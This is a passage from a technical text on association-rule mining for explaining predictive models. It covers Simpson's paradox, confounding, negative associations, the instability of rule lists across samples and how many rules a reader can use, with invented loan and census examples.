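In the mushroom data, most of the surplus rules had unnecessary conditions, and correcting for multiple tests removed comparatively few. The reverse was true in the shop data. An analyst who only removed rules with unnecessary conditions, or only corrected for multiple tests, would therefore have kept many misleading rules in one of the two data sets.

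Whether a condition adds anything can also depend on the purpose of the explanation. Hämäläinen and Webb give an example with 100 records, 50 of them in the class:

| | Shorter rule | Longer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Records covered | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, in the class | 50 (83%) | 30 (100%) |
| In the class among the rest | 0 of 40 (0%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| Difference | 83 points | 71 points |

The longer rule is significantly more reliable where it applies (p = 0.0004), so it is the better explanation for someone it covers. But the shorter rule better separates the whole class from the other records. Methods that rank by confidence or precision, such as CIE and Anchors, rank the longer rule higher. Li and colleagues' explanatory causal effect is based on the difference in the last row, so it ranks the shorter rule higher.

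Passing a test against shorter rules still doesn't make a combination an interaction, since two separate effects that add up will also pass.

### Correlated inputs and reversed associations

A pattern can survive all these tests and still give a false picture of the model. Suppose a bank's model makes approval ten percentage points more likely for applicants with a guarantor, whatever their income, and that mostly people with low incomes provide one. Some invented figures show the result:

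| Approved | With guarantor | Without guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 27 of 90 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| High income | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Everyone | 36 of 100 (36%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

A mining program would report "guarantor" as a strong sign of refusal, with a confidence of 64% and a lift of 1.4. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in the whole table reverses within every group. More data would only make the misleading association more statistically significant. Even if the model did not use guarantors as an input, they would still be associated with refusal in the table as a whole.

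*Specious rules* (2017) reports that such reversals, and associations that vanish within groups, are a common and serious problem in rule mining. The confounding variable doesn't have to appear in the rule, so comparing a rule with its parts can't always reveal the problem. In the loan example, "guarantor" is a single condition, so it has no parts to compare. The paper presents an algorithm that identifies likely confounders without testing every possible one.

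If the analyst already suspects a particular variable of confounding, *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* (2015) presents FastCMH, which tests each pattern within the categories of that variable, combines the results, and uses Tarone's idea to correct for the number of tests. In the loan example, this kind of test would compare the 36 approvals among applicants with a guarantor to the 34.2 expected from their incomes. The difference now has the right sign, but its standard error is 1.8, so 200 records are too few to confirm it.

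The forest-cover data in Webb's table show a different problem, in which negative associations produce rules that look strong. The data describe 581,012 plots of land, with 40 yes/no columns for the main type of soil. Each plot has only one main type, so most columns contain "no" almost everywhere. If all types were equally common, 97.5% of all plots would lack type 2, compared with 97.4% of plots without type 1. The rule "not type 1, therefore not type 2" thus has very high support and confidence, although the association is negative. The 197,183,686 rules with the highest support in these data were all of this kind. Any table with a separate column for each category can produce such rules, and a lift below 1 identifies them.

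The analyst can remove the effect of correlation by changing one value, keeping the rest, and rerunning the model. In the loan example, adding a guarantor to each application that lacks one would raise the approval rate in both income groups. But in the forest-cover data, switching on a second soil column gives a plot two main soil types, so the analyst has to treat the 40 soil columns as a single variable and switch the old type off as well. Even then, the new soil may never occur at that altitude, so it is best to try only the types found on otherwise similar plots.

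### Lists that change from sample to sample

A small change in how the data is prepared can add or remove a pattern. Suppose people's ages are evenly spread from 20 to 59, and a model predicts high incomes for everyone aged 38 or over. Cutting age at 40 gives the item "40 or over" a confidence of 100%, while cutting it at 30 gives "30 or over" a confidence of only 73%. If the minimum confidence is 80%, age appears in the first explanation but not the second, although the model is the same. Repeating the search with several cuts would reveal the problem.

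Thresholds create the same kind of jump. An itemset with a true support of 5.5% will fall below a 5% minimum in about a quarter of random samples of 1,000 records, but almost never in samples as large as the census extract.

One data set Webb used records what 59,602 visitors viewed in an online shop. With the minimum support set to the same percentage, the search returned 7,173 rules from all the data but 22,135 from half of it. Supports vary more in smaller samples, and Llinares López and colleagues note that most databases contain many more rare patterns than common ones. More itemsets therefore fall just below the minimum than just above it, so chance variation moves more of them above the minimum than below it.

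A simple measure of stability is the Jaccard index, the number of patterns on both lists divided by the number on either. Take the six records used earlier to illustrate closed itemsets, in which seven closed itemsets held in at least half the records. Adding one record that contains only item a changes the list as follows:

| | Closed itemsets |
|---|---|
| On both lists | b, be, abe, bc, bd |
| Only before | bce, abde |
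| Only after | a |

The index is 5/8, or 0.63. Item a joins the list because it no longer appears in exactly the same records as abe, while bce and abde leave it because they now appear in fewer than half of the records. One record in seven is a large change, but a single record can also make an itemset closed in a table of thousands.

The index applies to the whole list. For a single pattern, an analyst can count how often it returns when the search runs on many resampled tables, as iterative random forests do. Near-duplicates distort this count. If "married" and "lives with a spouse" cover almost the same people and each run lists only one of them, each may appear in only half the runs, even though every run found essentially the same pattern. The analyst can avoid this by grouping patterns that cover nearly the same records before counting.

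High stability rules out chance as the source of a pattern, but it doesn't rule out the other failures. The misleading "guarantor" pattern would appear in nearly every resample, and so would "pregnant and female".

### More patterns than a reader can use

A list of rules may be too long to be useful even if every rule has passed every test. In Webb's mushroom data, 1,351 rules remained after the hold-out test. Students needed 13 seconds per case with a single anchor, and at that rate, reading all the rules once would take almost five hours.

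Methods that build explanations for people, such as CFIRE, return far fewer patterns, but a shorter list is less complete. For example, CIE needed 40 itemsets for the question topics, and a reader who sees only the first ten misses much of the explanation.

User studies give only limited guidance on how many conditions an explanation should include. The Anchors study showed students at most two explanations, and the CIE study relied on ratings, so neither establishes how many conditions a person can use correctly. The usual limit of two to four conditions is a reasonable convention that also keeps the search short.

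Analysts can reduce the burden by showing people only the patterns that cover their own record. A rejected applicant does not need rules about other customers. For an auditor who wants to understand the whole model, the analyst can rank the tested patterns, show a few, and state how many others passed and what share of the model's predictions the short list reproduces. The auditor can then judge how much is missing and ask for more.
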